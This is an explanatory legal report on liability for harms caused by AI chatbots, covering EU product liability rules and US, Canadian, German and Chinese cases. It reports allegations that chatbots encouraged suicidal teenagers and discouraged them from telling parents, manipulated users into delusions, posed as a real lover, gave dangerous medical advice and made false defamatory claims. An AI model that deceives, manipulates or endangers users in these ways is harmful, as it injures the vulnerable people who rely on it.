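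"Control" is defined broadly here to include changes by others that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. If the Munich firm fine-tuned the model through the developer's own service, the developer would struggle to argue that the change was outside its control. The developer might have a stronger case if the firm had downloaded an open model and removed its safeguards in breach of the licence. The directive therefore partly addresses Wang and colleagues' worry that courts could not separate a laboratory's work from a deployer's. The patient can sue the firm without separating the two, but she would still have to separate them to hold the developer liable.

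Companies that only sell the chatbot under their own brand also count as manufacturers, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news article about AI agents, explains. If a pharmacy chain put its name on the Munich firm's chatbot, the patient could sue the chain as well. A clinic that only uses the chatbot is probably not a manufacturer, so the patient would need another basis for suing it, such as negligence.

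### What the patient must prove

Liability under the directive is strict, so the patient must prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the firm presented the chatbot, how people could be expected to use it, the needs of its intended users, and any ability to keep learning after release. A warning that answers are "not medical advice" would be relevant, but it would carry less weight if the firm advertised the chatbot for questions about medicines. The later release of a safer chatbot would not by itself show that this one was defective. The firm cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to her.

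The firm could argue that it gave her only bad information, and the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old law that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The patient could reply that her advice came from software, which is now a product, rather than from a columnist. Her argument seems stronger, since a law that names AI systems would achieve little if it ignored their output, but no court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

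She also needs evidence that only the companies have. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order them to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, records of the conversation and the version of the model that produced it. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets but does not have to let the companies withhold them. It can also require the companies to present technical material in a form she can understand. Reed Smith expects this to be a significant change in countries where courts have rarely ordered such disclosure.

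Several presumptions then help her:

- The court presumes a defect if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- It presumes a defect if she shows that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- It presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury.
- Once a defect is established, it presumes causation if the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
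- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, it presumes a defect, causation or both, provided that she shows what she alleges is likely.

The companies can try to rebut any of these. Causation should be fairly easy for her to establish, because bleeding is the harm that a warning about warfarin and ibuprofen is meant to prevent. A defect would be harder to establish, because she would call the answer an obvious malfunction, like a phone charger catching fire, while the firm would say that every chatbot sometimes makes mistakes. If the court agreed with the firm, she could still try to show that a defect was likely.

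The delay to the AI Act makes the presumption about safety rules less useful to her. The Act's high-risk duties for medical devices do not begin until August 2028, so someone injured in 2027 cannot rely on a breach of them. If the chatbot is a medical device, she could still rely on existing medical device law. Her chances may also depend on where she sues. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", which may or may not be compatible with the directive.

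### How the companies can defend themselves

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that its product was probably safe when it went on sale. This defence is much narrower for software that the manufacturer still controls, because the manufacturer remains liable if the defect comes from an update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Suppose the chatbot gave the right answer in February, but the American developer's revision of the model in March made it worse. The Munich firm could not defend itself by pointing to its February tests, because it had consented to a component that the developer keeps revising.

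A company can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The company's own ignorance is not enough. The interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen is well known, and a short test would have shown whether the chatbot warned about it. A company would have a better chance with a kind of failure that no researcher had yet seen. Because of this defence, Matthias's responsibility gap could still leave a victim without compensation. Member states can partly close the gap by restricting the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland excludes it, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering.

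The court may reduce her award if she was partly at fault, for instance because she ignored a clear warning, but not because someone else contributed, such as a pharmacist who sold her the ibuprofen without asking about other medicines. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Her right generally ends ten years after the chatbot went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

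If the Munich firm pays her, it can try to recover the money from the developer under national law. The directive protects victims from contracts that limit liability, but it gives a small firm little protection against a large supplier's terms. Its one special rule on the subject favours small suppliers, by holding a manufacturer to an agreement not to reclaim money from a small maker of defective software. The rule does not help the Munich firm, because its supplier is the larger company.

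### What the patient would recover

Suppose the patient lost €5,000 in wages and a German court values her pain and suffering at €8,000. She can claim both, because the directive covers financial losses from an injury and leaves compensation for pain to national law. If her health insurer paid a €9,000 hospital bill and took over her right to claim it, the insurer can sue for that sum. Psychological harm also counts if it is medically recognised, so distress alone is probably not enough.

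The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of data that people do not use for work, but not purely financial losses. Suppose the chatbot had instead told her that her insurer would pay for a €4,000 treatment, and the insurer refused. She would be €4,000 poorer but uninjured, so she would recover nothing under the directive, however defective the chatbot was.

She could still use other national laws, which the directive leaves in place. In Germany, her best claim would probably be under her contract with the firm, because ordinary negligence law there seldom compensates purely financial loss. This limit matters more when AI agents handle money. According to ActuIA, the bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses themselves.

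The directive compensates only individuals, so companies cannot use it to recover their own losses. It also excludes property used exclusively for work. Discrimination and reputational damage are not covered unless they lead to a recognised illness or another harm on the directive's list.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have covered fault-based claims under national law, including claims against deployers, for any kind of loss that national law already compensated. It would not have created strict liability, but it would have required the Commission to consider strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after the rules took effect.

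The proposal would have helped claimants in two main ways. First, a court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, even before the victim sued. If a company in a lawsuit refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Second, the court would sometimes have presumed that a company's fault led to the AI's output. The claimant would have had to prove the fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and prove that the output caused the harm. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only if the link between fault and output was excessively difficult to prove.

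The proposal would have helped the patient little against the Munich firm, since she can already obtain evidence from it and does not need to prove fault. It would have helped her more against a clinic that used the chatbot to answer patients' messages and ignored instructions to keep its list of medicines up to date. Once she proved that failure, the court could have presumed that the outdated list led to the wrong answer. Under existing law, she may have to prove that link herself.

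The proposal could also have helped a job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment system. The Product Liability Directive does not apply to the applicant, who has lost income but was not injured. But the proposal would not have created a right to compensation where national law gave none. If German law did not compensate the patient for her €4,000 treatment, easier access to evidence would not have helped her.

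### The debate over bringing it back

The European Parliament debated AI liability rules on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission had withdrawn the proposal as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. She wanted a new law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

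Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the omnibus, disagreed, saying that those calling for more regulation were living on "a completely different planet". She argued that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it have yet to take effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had likewise said at a summit in Dublin that month that the Act was enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents.

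Positions in this debate do not strictly follow party lines. Uuk lists Axel Voss, a centre-right German member of the European Parliament, among those who see gaps in the law, and Voss has criticised how the Commission enforces the AI Act. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Van Sparrentak's comparison with a phone charger is weaker than it sounds. From 9 December, the maker of a defective AI product that burns down a house will be liable in much the same way as the charger's maker, at least in countries that have passed the necessary law. But Kokalari's answer has a larger flaw, because the AI Act does not compensate anyone.

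The case for a new law is strongest for harms that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The directive does not cover harm caused during testing, because it applies only once a company has put a product on the market or into service. If an unreleased model broke into another firm's computers, that firm would have to rely on national negligence law. The withdrawn proposal might have made negligence easier to prove, but it would not have made the developer pay regardless of fault, so reviving it would not give van Sparrentak everything she wants.

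Opponents could reasonably prefer to see how courts apply the Product Liability Directive before adding another law. The Commission must review it by December 2030. Waiting until then would do little harm to an injured patient, since the directive already covers her, but the rejected job applicant and the hacked firm would have to rely on national laws that differ between countries.

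## What have courts decided when a chatbot's answers caused harm?

The United States has no equivalent of the Product Liability Directive. People there who believe a chatbot injured them rely mainly on state law that judges developed for cars, medicines and newspapers, and most of their cases are at an early stage. Their complaints contain only allegations, and a judge who refuses to dismiss a complaint assumes those allegations are true and decides only that the law might then provide a remedy. A settlement ends the case without a finding about what happened.

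### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that the app misrepresented itself as a real person and a lover, and that her son's mental health declined severely soon after he began using it.

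Character Technologies asked federal judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that product liability law did not apply because the chatbot is software, not a tangible good. It also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds much precedent for this second argument, since courts have often dismissed claims that a film, song or game led a young person to violence or suicide.

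Conway rejected most of the motion on 21 May 2025. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, while a character's gloomy opinion of life is clearly an idea expressed within it. A tendency to agree with whatever a user believes is harder to classify, because it results from how the developer trained the model but appears only in what the chatbot writes.

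Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU, a university institute in Tennessee, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. MLex, a legal news service, adds that the company would have had to support its argument with evidence later in the case. Futurism reports that Conway dismissed a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress but allowed the product liability claims to continue against the company, Google and the founders. Google allegedly helped develop the technology, so the ruling left open the possibility that a company further up the supply chain would have to pay damages.

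Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026, on terms they did not publish. No court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused the boy's death. In the pharmacy case, too, a settlement pays the father but no forum judges the chain's conduct. The May 2025 ruling remains useful to other claimants, but it is a trial judge's preliminary decision that other courts need not follow. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope, but he also thought lawsuits could extinguish the AI industry.

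### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists seven claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each brought once under strict liability and once under negligence. The others are unfair competition, wrongful death and a "survival action", which is a claim Adam could have brought himself had he lived.

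OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases so that one court could manage them together. He paused all twelve until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Not all the cases concern deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion for coordination, which described eight of the cases and listed five deaths among them, of people aged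 16 to 48. In other cases the claimants survived what they call delusional disorders. Their lawyers allege harms including involuntary hospitalization, damaged reputations and debt, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025).

The court in *Raine* had not ruled on duty, defect or causation by February 2026, when the law firm Arnold & Porter reviewed the case in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Mondaq). The coordinated proceeding was still open in October, when lawyers expected more cases to join it.

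One of those new cases concerns the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), allege that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations and convinced him over about three months that life was suffering. The same organisation represents Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are both recovering and who allege that ChatGPT manipulated them into psychosis.

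Two other suits from 2026 are closer to the pharmacy case. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died after reducing her daily dose of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT designed the dose-reduction schedule and was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit filed in July by a Florida pastor. He alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

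State governments have also sued. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Texas filed a similar suit later that month. A state that sues over misleading claims usually does not have to prove that the product caused a particular person's injury, which is the hardest part of the private cases.

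### Is the chatbot a product?

Strict liability covers products, so a claimant who relies on it has to show that the chatbot is a product. Developers argue that their chatbots provide information or a service. American courts have long protected publishers from strict liability for wrong information. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California ruled against two people who had become seriously ill after using an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, even though the book itself is one.

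Wan's parents could distinguish their case from the encyclopedia case, because an encyclopedia gives every reader the same text, while they allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter. But this argument makes the chatbot look more like a doctor, and American law generally judges doctors by negligence, not strict liability. The better route to strict liability is probably the one Conway left open, which would require the parents to identify a design fault, such as a failure to stop when someone asks for help coming off an essential medicine.

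The Raines have pleaded negligence as well as strict liability because a negligence claim does not depend on whether the chatbot is a product. Their case could continue even if the court ruled that the chatbot is not a product.

### Defective design and the duty of care

California law gives a claimant two ways to prove a design defect. Under the first test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals. Under the second test, the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The second test suits a chatbot better, since consumers have no settled expectations about how a chatbot should respond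 to a suicidal teenager, and the company has most of the evidence about alternative designs.

To show that a safer design was possible, the Raines allege that ChatGPT could already block requests for copyrighted material and that OpenAI chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, the added burden of the precaution may have been small, which would also count against OpenAI under Learned Hand's formula. OpenAI could answer that ending a conversation abruptly might leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. A court would need expert evidence to decide which design is safer.

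OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals supports both sides. It suggests that the safeguards often worked as intended, but also that the system detected signs of danger more than 100 times and the conversations still continued. According to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT and broke its terms of service. A manufacturer can usually use misuse as a defence only if it could not have foreseen it, and teenagers commonly ignore terms of service.

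A negligence claim also requires a duty of care, which is harder to establish when the victim never used the chatbot. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that it could not have known his plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

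Ordinary negligence law supports this defence, because it seldom requires people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The main exception is for special relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. A company with hundreds of millions of users does not know each of them as a therapist knows a patient, and warning the police about every violent remark would expose many harmless people to investigation.

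But the claimant also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Someone who helps to create a danger normally owes a duty of care to the people it threatens, whether or not they had a duty to warn. OpenAI's argument about warnings therefore does not answer this allegation. Its argument about knowledge does, but that argument depends on what the gunman wrote and whether OpenAI's systems flagged it.

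The legal position changes once someone has warned the company of the danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended and hand over copies of the man's conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order was meant to protect her while the case continued and did not decide whether OpenAI had been at fault.

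### Who caused the harm?

According to the Minnesota article, many of these cases will probably depend on causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death, but there are exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a careless defendant can still be liable for a suicide if the carelessness caused a mental illness that left the victim unable to resist the impulse, but not if the victim understood the act and could have resisted. The court was stricter with defendants who had meant to cause serious distress.

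This rule explains why the complaints describe psychological dependence and delusions in such detail. In *Shamblin*, for example, the family of a 23-year-old allege that ChatGPT caused both his mental illness and his suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The rule also explains why OpenAI emphasizes Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, which suggest that he might have died even without ChatGPT. But a defendant who makes an existing illness worse can still be liable for the additional harm. The Habib case may test causation more directly, since the family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death.

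In 2025 a Connecticut man, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions. Both estates are suing OpenAI, his in federal court and hers in a California state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause his estate's case because it overlapped with hers. In April 2026 the judge refused, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, Courthouse News reports. The judge did not rule on the merits of the claims. The two deaths raise different problems of causation. Soelberg used ChatGPT himself, and his decision to take his own life might break the causal chain between the chatbot and his death. His mother made no choice that could break the chain, but his decision to kill her might.

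Claimants in the medical cases do not need to show that the chatbot overpowered anyone's will. People who ask for a schedule and follow it are using the answer for its obvious purpose, so their choice is a weak reason to excuse the developer. The claimants must still prove that the advice caused the harm. Wan's parents must show that their daughter would not have stopped the drug in the same way without ChatGPT, and that stopping it led to her death. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested this claim. The pastor must show that earlier treatment would have prevented at least some of his injury.

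### False statements about people and facts

Chatbots also harm people by making false statements about them. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. The summary falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host who was not involved in the lawsuit, as someone accused of embezzling the organisation's money. Riehl checked, found the accusation was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

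A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, for several reasons that were each sufficient. The court found that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact, because OpenAI warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes and Riehl had good reason to doubt this answer. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and he could not. He had also suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

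The finding on negligence may matter most in later cases. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system known to invent facts. The court replied that OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned about the rest, and that holding it liable for releasing an imperfect system would amount to strict liability. The finding about reasonable readers is easier to distinguish from later cases, since it relied on the journalist being sceptical and checking the answer within hours.

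Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because the AI-written summary above Google's search results said that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar firms, but not Wolf River. The company alleges that customers cancelled contracts because of the summary, and it claims more than $100 million. If it can prove that the summary caused the cancellations, it will have evidence that readers believed the false statement and that the company lost business as a result, which Walters did not have.

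Wolf River's task could also be easier if it counts as a private figure, because it might then need to prove only negligence. But Minnesota's supreme court has required companies to prove actual malice against media defendants when the statement concerns a matter of legitimate public interest, and Google could argue that this rule covers its search results. An automated summary has no state of mind for a jury to examine, so if Wolf River must prove actual malice, its best evidence may be what happened after Google learned of the error.

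A Chinese court reached a result similar to the one in Georgia, but through different reasoning. A man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it gave false information about one of the campuses. When he objected, it answered that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. He later showed it the correct information and sued its developer for 9,999 yuan.

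The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim in a ruling that became public in January 2026. It held that the chatbot was not a legal person and so could not make a promise of its own, and that nothing showed the company had meant to be bound by the offer. The court classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so it required proof of fault. The developer had used accepted methods to improve accuracy and had displayed warnings, and Liang had not shown that the error caused him any loss. The court distinguished ordinary mistakes from content that Chinese law prohibits, for which developers have stricter duties.

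| Case | What the claimant must prove about fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Actual malice | Walters was a public figure |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Negligence, or possibly actual malice | It depends on whether Minnesota's rule for companies and media defendants applies |
| The Hangzhou case | Failure to take reasonable care | The court treated the chatbot as a service |

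None of these is strict liability. The Georgia and Hangzhou courts both gave weight to warnings, which is reasonable when the person reading the answer can check it. A warning gives less protection to a company like Wolf River, because its customers are the ones who read it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares and gave little weight to general information elsewhere on the airline's website, but in that case the business was speaking about its own services.

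### Did the lawsuits make chatbots safer?

Several safety features appeared soon after families sued:

| Lawsuits | Later change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, October 2024 | Character.AI announced new protections for minors within days, and a separate model for teenagers in December | Wide press coverage, and another suit in December |
| *Raine*, August 2025 | OpenAI described planned safeguards the same day and introduced parental controls in September | The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September |
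| Three more suits against Character.AI, September 2025 | Character.AI said in October that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s | The same inquiry, and a new California law on companion chatbots |
| Seven suits over GPT-4o, November 2025 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 | OpenAI had already tried to retire the model in August 2025, but restored it when users complained |

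The timing alone does not show that the suits caused the changes. OpenAI announced new safeguards on the day the Raines sued, so it must have been working on at least some of them already. It had also released GPT-5 earlier that month, and reported that the new model gave fewer bad answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The lawsuit may still have hastened the announcement, in which OpenAI said that recent tragic cases had persuaded it to share its plans sooner.

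Character.AI's decision about minors is better evidence of outside pressure, because it meant giving up a group of users. But regulators, legislators and parents were pressing the company at the same time as the claimants, who had filed three new complaints in September (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children*). Internal documents could show whose pressure influenced the decision most, although settlements usually keep such documents private. Researchers could also compare companies that were sued with similar ones that were not.

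American courts generally do not accept safety improvements made after an injury as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. California makes an exception for strict product liability, so the Raines might be able to use OpenAI's new safeguards as evidence that a safer design was possible.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle some of these disputes. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products. Injured people and attorneys general could then sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape this liability, and states could keep stronger protections. Developers could no longer argue that a chatbot is not a product, but claimants would still have to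 prove causation, and the First Amendment would still apply.

In October 2026, a House Democrat published draft legislation also meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Other proposals would restrict state law, which supplies nearly all the claims in the cases above. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists California's law on training data summaries among the draft's targets. Most injury suits would probably survive, because ordinary negligence and product liability law applies to every industry and does not specifically regulate AI. A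 developer might still argue that a claim about how it trained a model amounts to regulating development.

Senators were discussing a broader measure in September, but the negotiators had not published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the measure would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. Its effect on injury suits would depend on whether "state AI laws" included the general rules that judges apply to AI, and whether injured people could sue for a breach of the new duty, which would not help the Raines if it were limited to catastrophes.

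None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by the time it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act would then need a new Democratic sponsor in the Senate.

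## When does the business that deploys an AI system pay?

OpenAI and Character Technologies offer their own chatbots to the public, but most businesses use another company's model under their own name, as the pharmacy chain did. A customer who gets a wrong answer usually knows only that name, so a harmed customer will tend to sue the deployer first. The deployer may then try to pass the cost to its supplier or insurer.

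### The airline and its chatbot

The best-known ruling against such a business is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved relatives. Its chatbot said that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But the same answer linked to a page where the airline said it refuses claims made after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay.

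Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it. Because he treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, he did not need to rely on vicarious liability.

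Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The company owed him a duty of care because he was its customer. Rivers found the reliance reasonable because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, which included C$650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees.

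The finding of carelessness rests on very little evidence. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish whether it was generative AI. Nobody described how the airline had tested it either. Rivers inferred carelessness mainly because the airline could not explain why customers should check one page against another. A deployer that could show the results of checking its chatbot's refund answers against its written policy would have a better defence. The developer in the Hangzhou case won partly on evidence of that kind. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted term could have protected it.

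In an email to other scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law academic Hedley (2024) called the Moffatt ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier law on tools that follow a fixed program. Both descriptions are fair. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it rests on the ordinary principle that a business answers for what its website tells customers, and a company would struggle to persuade a higher court to abandon that principle.

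German courts have since applied a similar principle to false statements about companies and organisations. Two weeks after *Moffatt*, a court in Kiel ruled against a business-information website whose software had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The court held the website's operator responsible even though no employee had been involved. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted a false claim about a campaign group's funding. These cases extend the principle from customers who rely on a statement to outsiders harmed by it. But both cases were about stopping false statements, and a claimant who wants compensation may have to prove more.

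The father in the pharmacy case is also an outsider, since only his daughter used the assistant. He would bring an ordinary negligence claim for his injury. Under *Moffatt*, the chain could not argue that the assistant was responsible for its own actions, but he would still have to show that the chain owed him a duty of care and had been careless.

### When a supplier shares the liability

Moffatt sued only the airline. A deployer's supplier may also have to pay if it was careless, supplied a defective product, or took over part of the deployer's job and with it the deployer's legal duties. The leading case on this last theory concerns hiring software rather than generative AI.

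Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and all of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. His surviving federal claims are for "disparate impact", meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

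American discrimination law mainly regulates employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, someone who acts on the employer's behalf and under its control. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on that basis. She reasoned that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than merely applying employers' criteria "in a rote way".

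Control is the weakest part of this theory. Employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules, so it seems odd to say they control how it screens applicants. Chang answers that the legal test is whether the employer has a right of control, even one it rarely uses. Employers can override a recommendation, reconfigure or switch off a feature, audit the results or end the contract. A clause calling the vendor an "independent contractor" does not decide this, because courts look at the actual relationship. The right to end a contract is weak evidence of control, since every customer has it, and a test that relied on it would turn almost every supplier into an agent. The power to override individual recommendations or reconfigure features is better evidence.

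Chang would make a vendor's status as an agent depend on how much weight its software carries in the decision. This would cover a vendor that scores applicants, but not one that only stores their applications in a database. A company that uses a general-purpose model to rank applicants could therefore be an agent. The laboratory that made the model would be harder to include, because it may not know that anyone is using the model for hiring. The theory also depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it does not transfer easily to the pharmacy case. The father would have to rely on the laboratory's own carelessness or on product liability.

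### Where the Workday case stands

On 16 May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group action against Workday for applicants aged 40 and over. More than 15,000 people have joined the action. According to Chang, Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period covered.

Workday has tried to end the age claim by arguing that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. Two federal appeals courts have held the same. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question before trial, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026). The age claim could therefore still fail on a later appeal, even if the agency theory survives.

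Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports a June ruling that California's discrimination law can apply to screening of applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Judge Lin also allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in a person's employment history as a sign of disability to proceed. Workday says the allegations are false and that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

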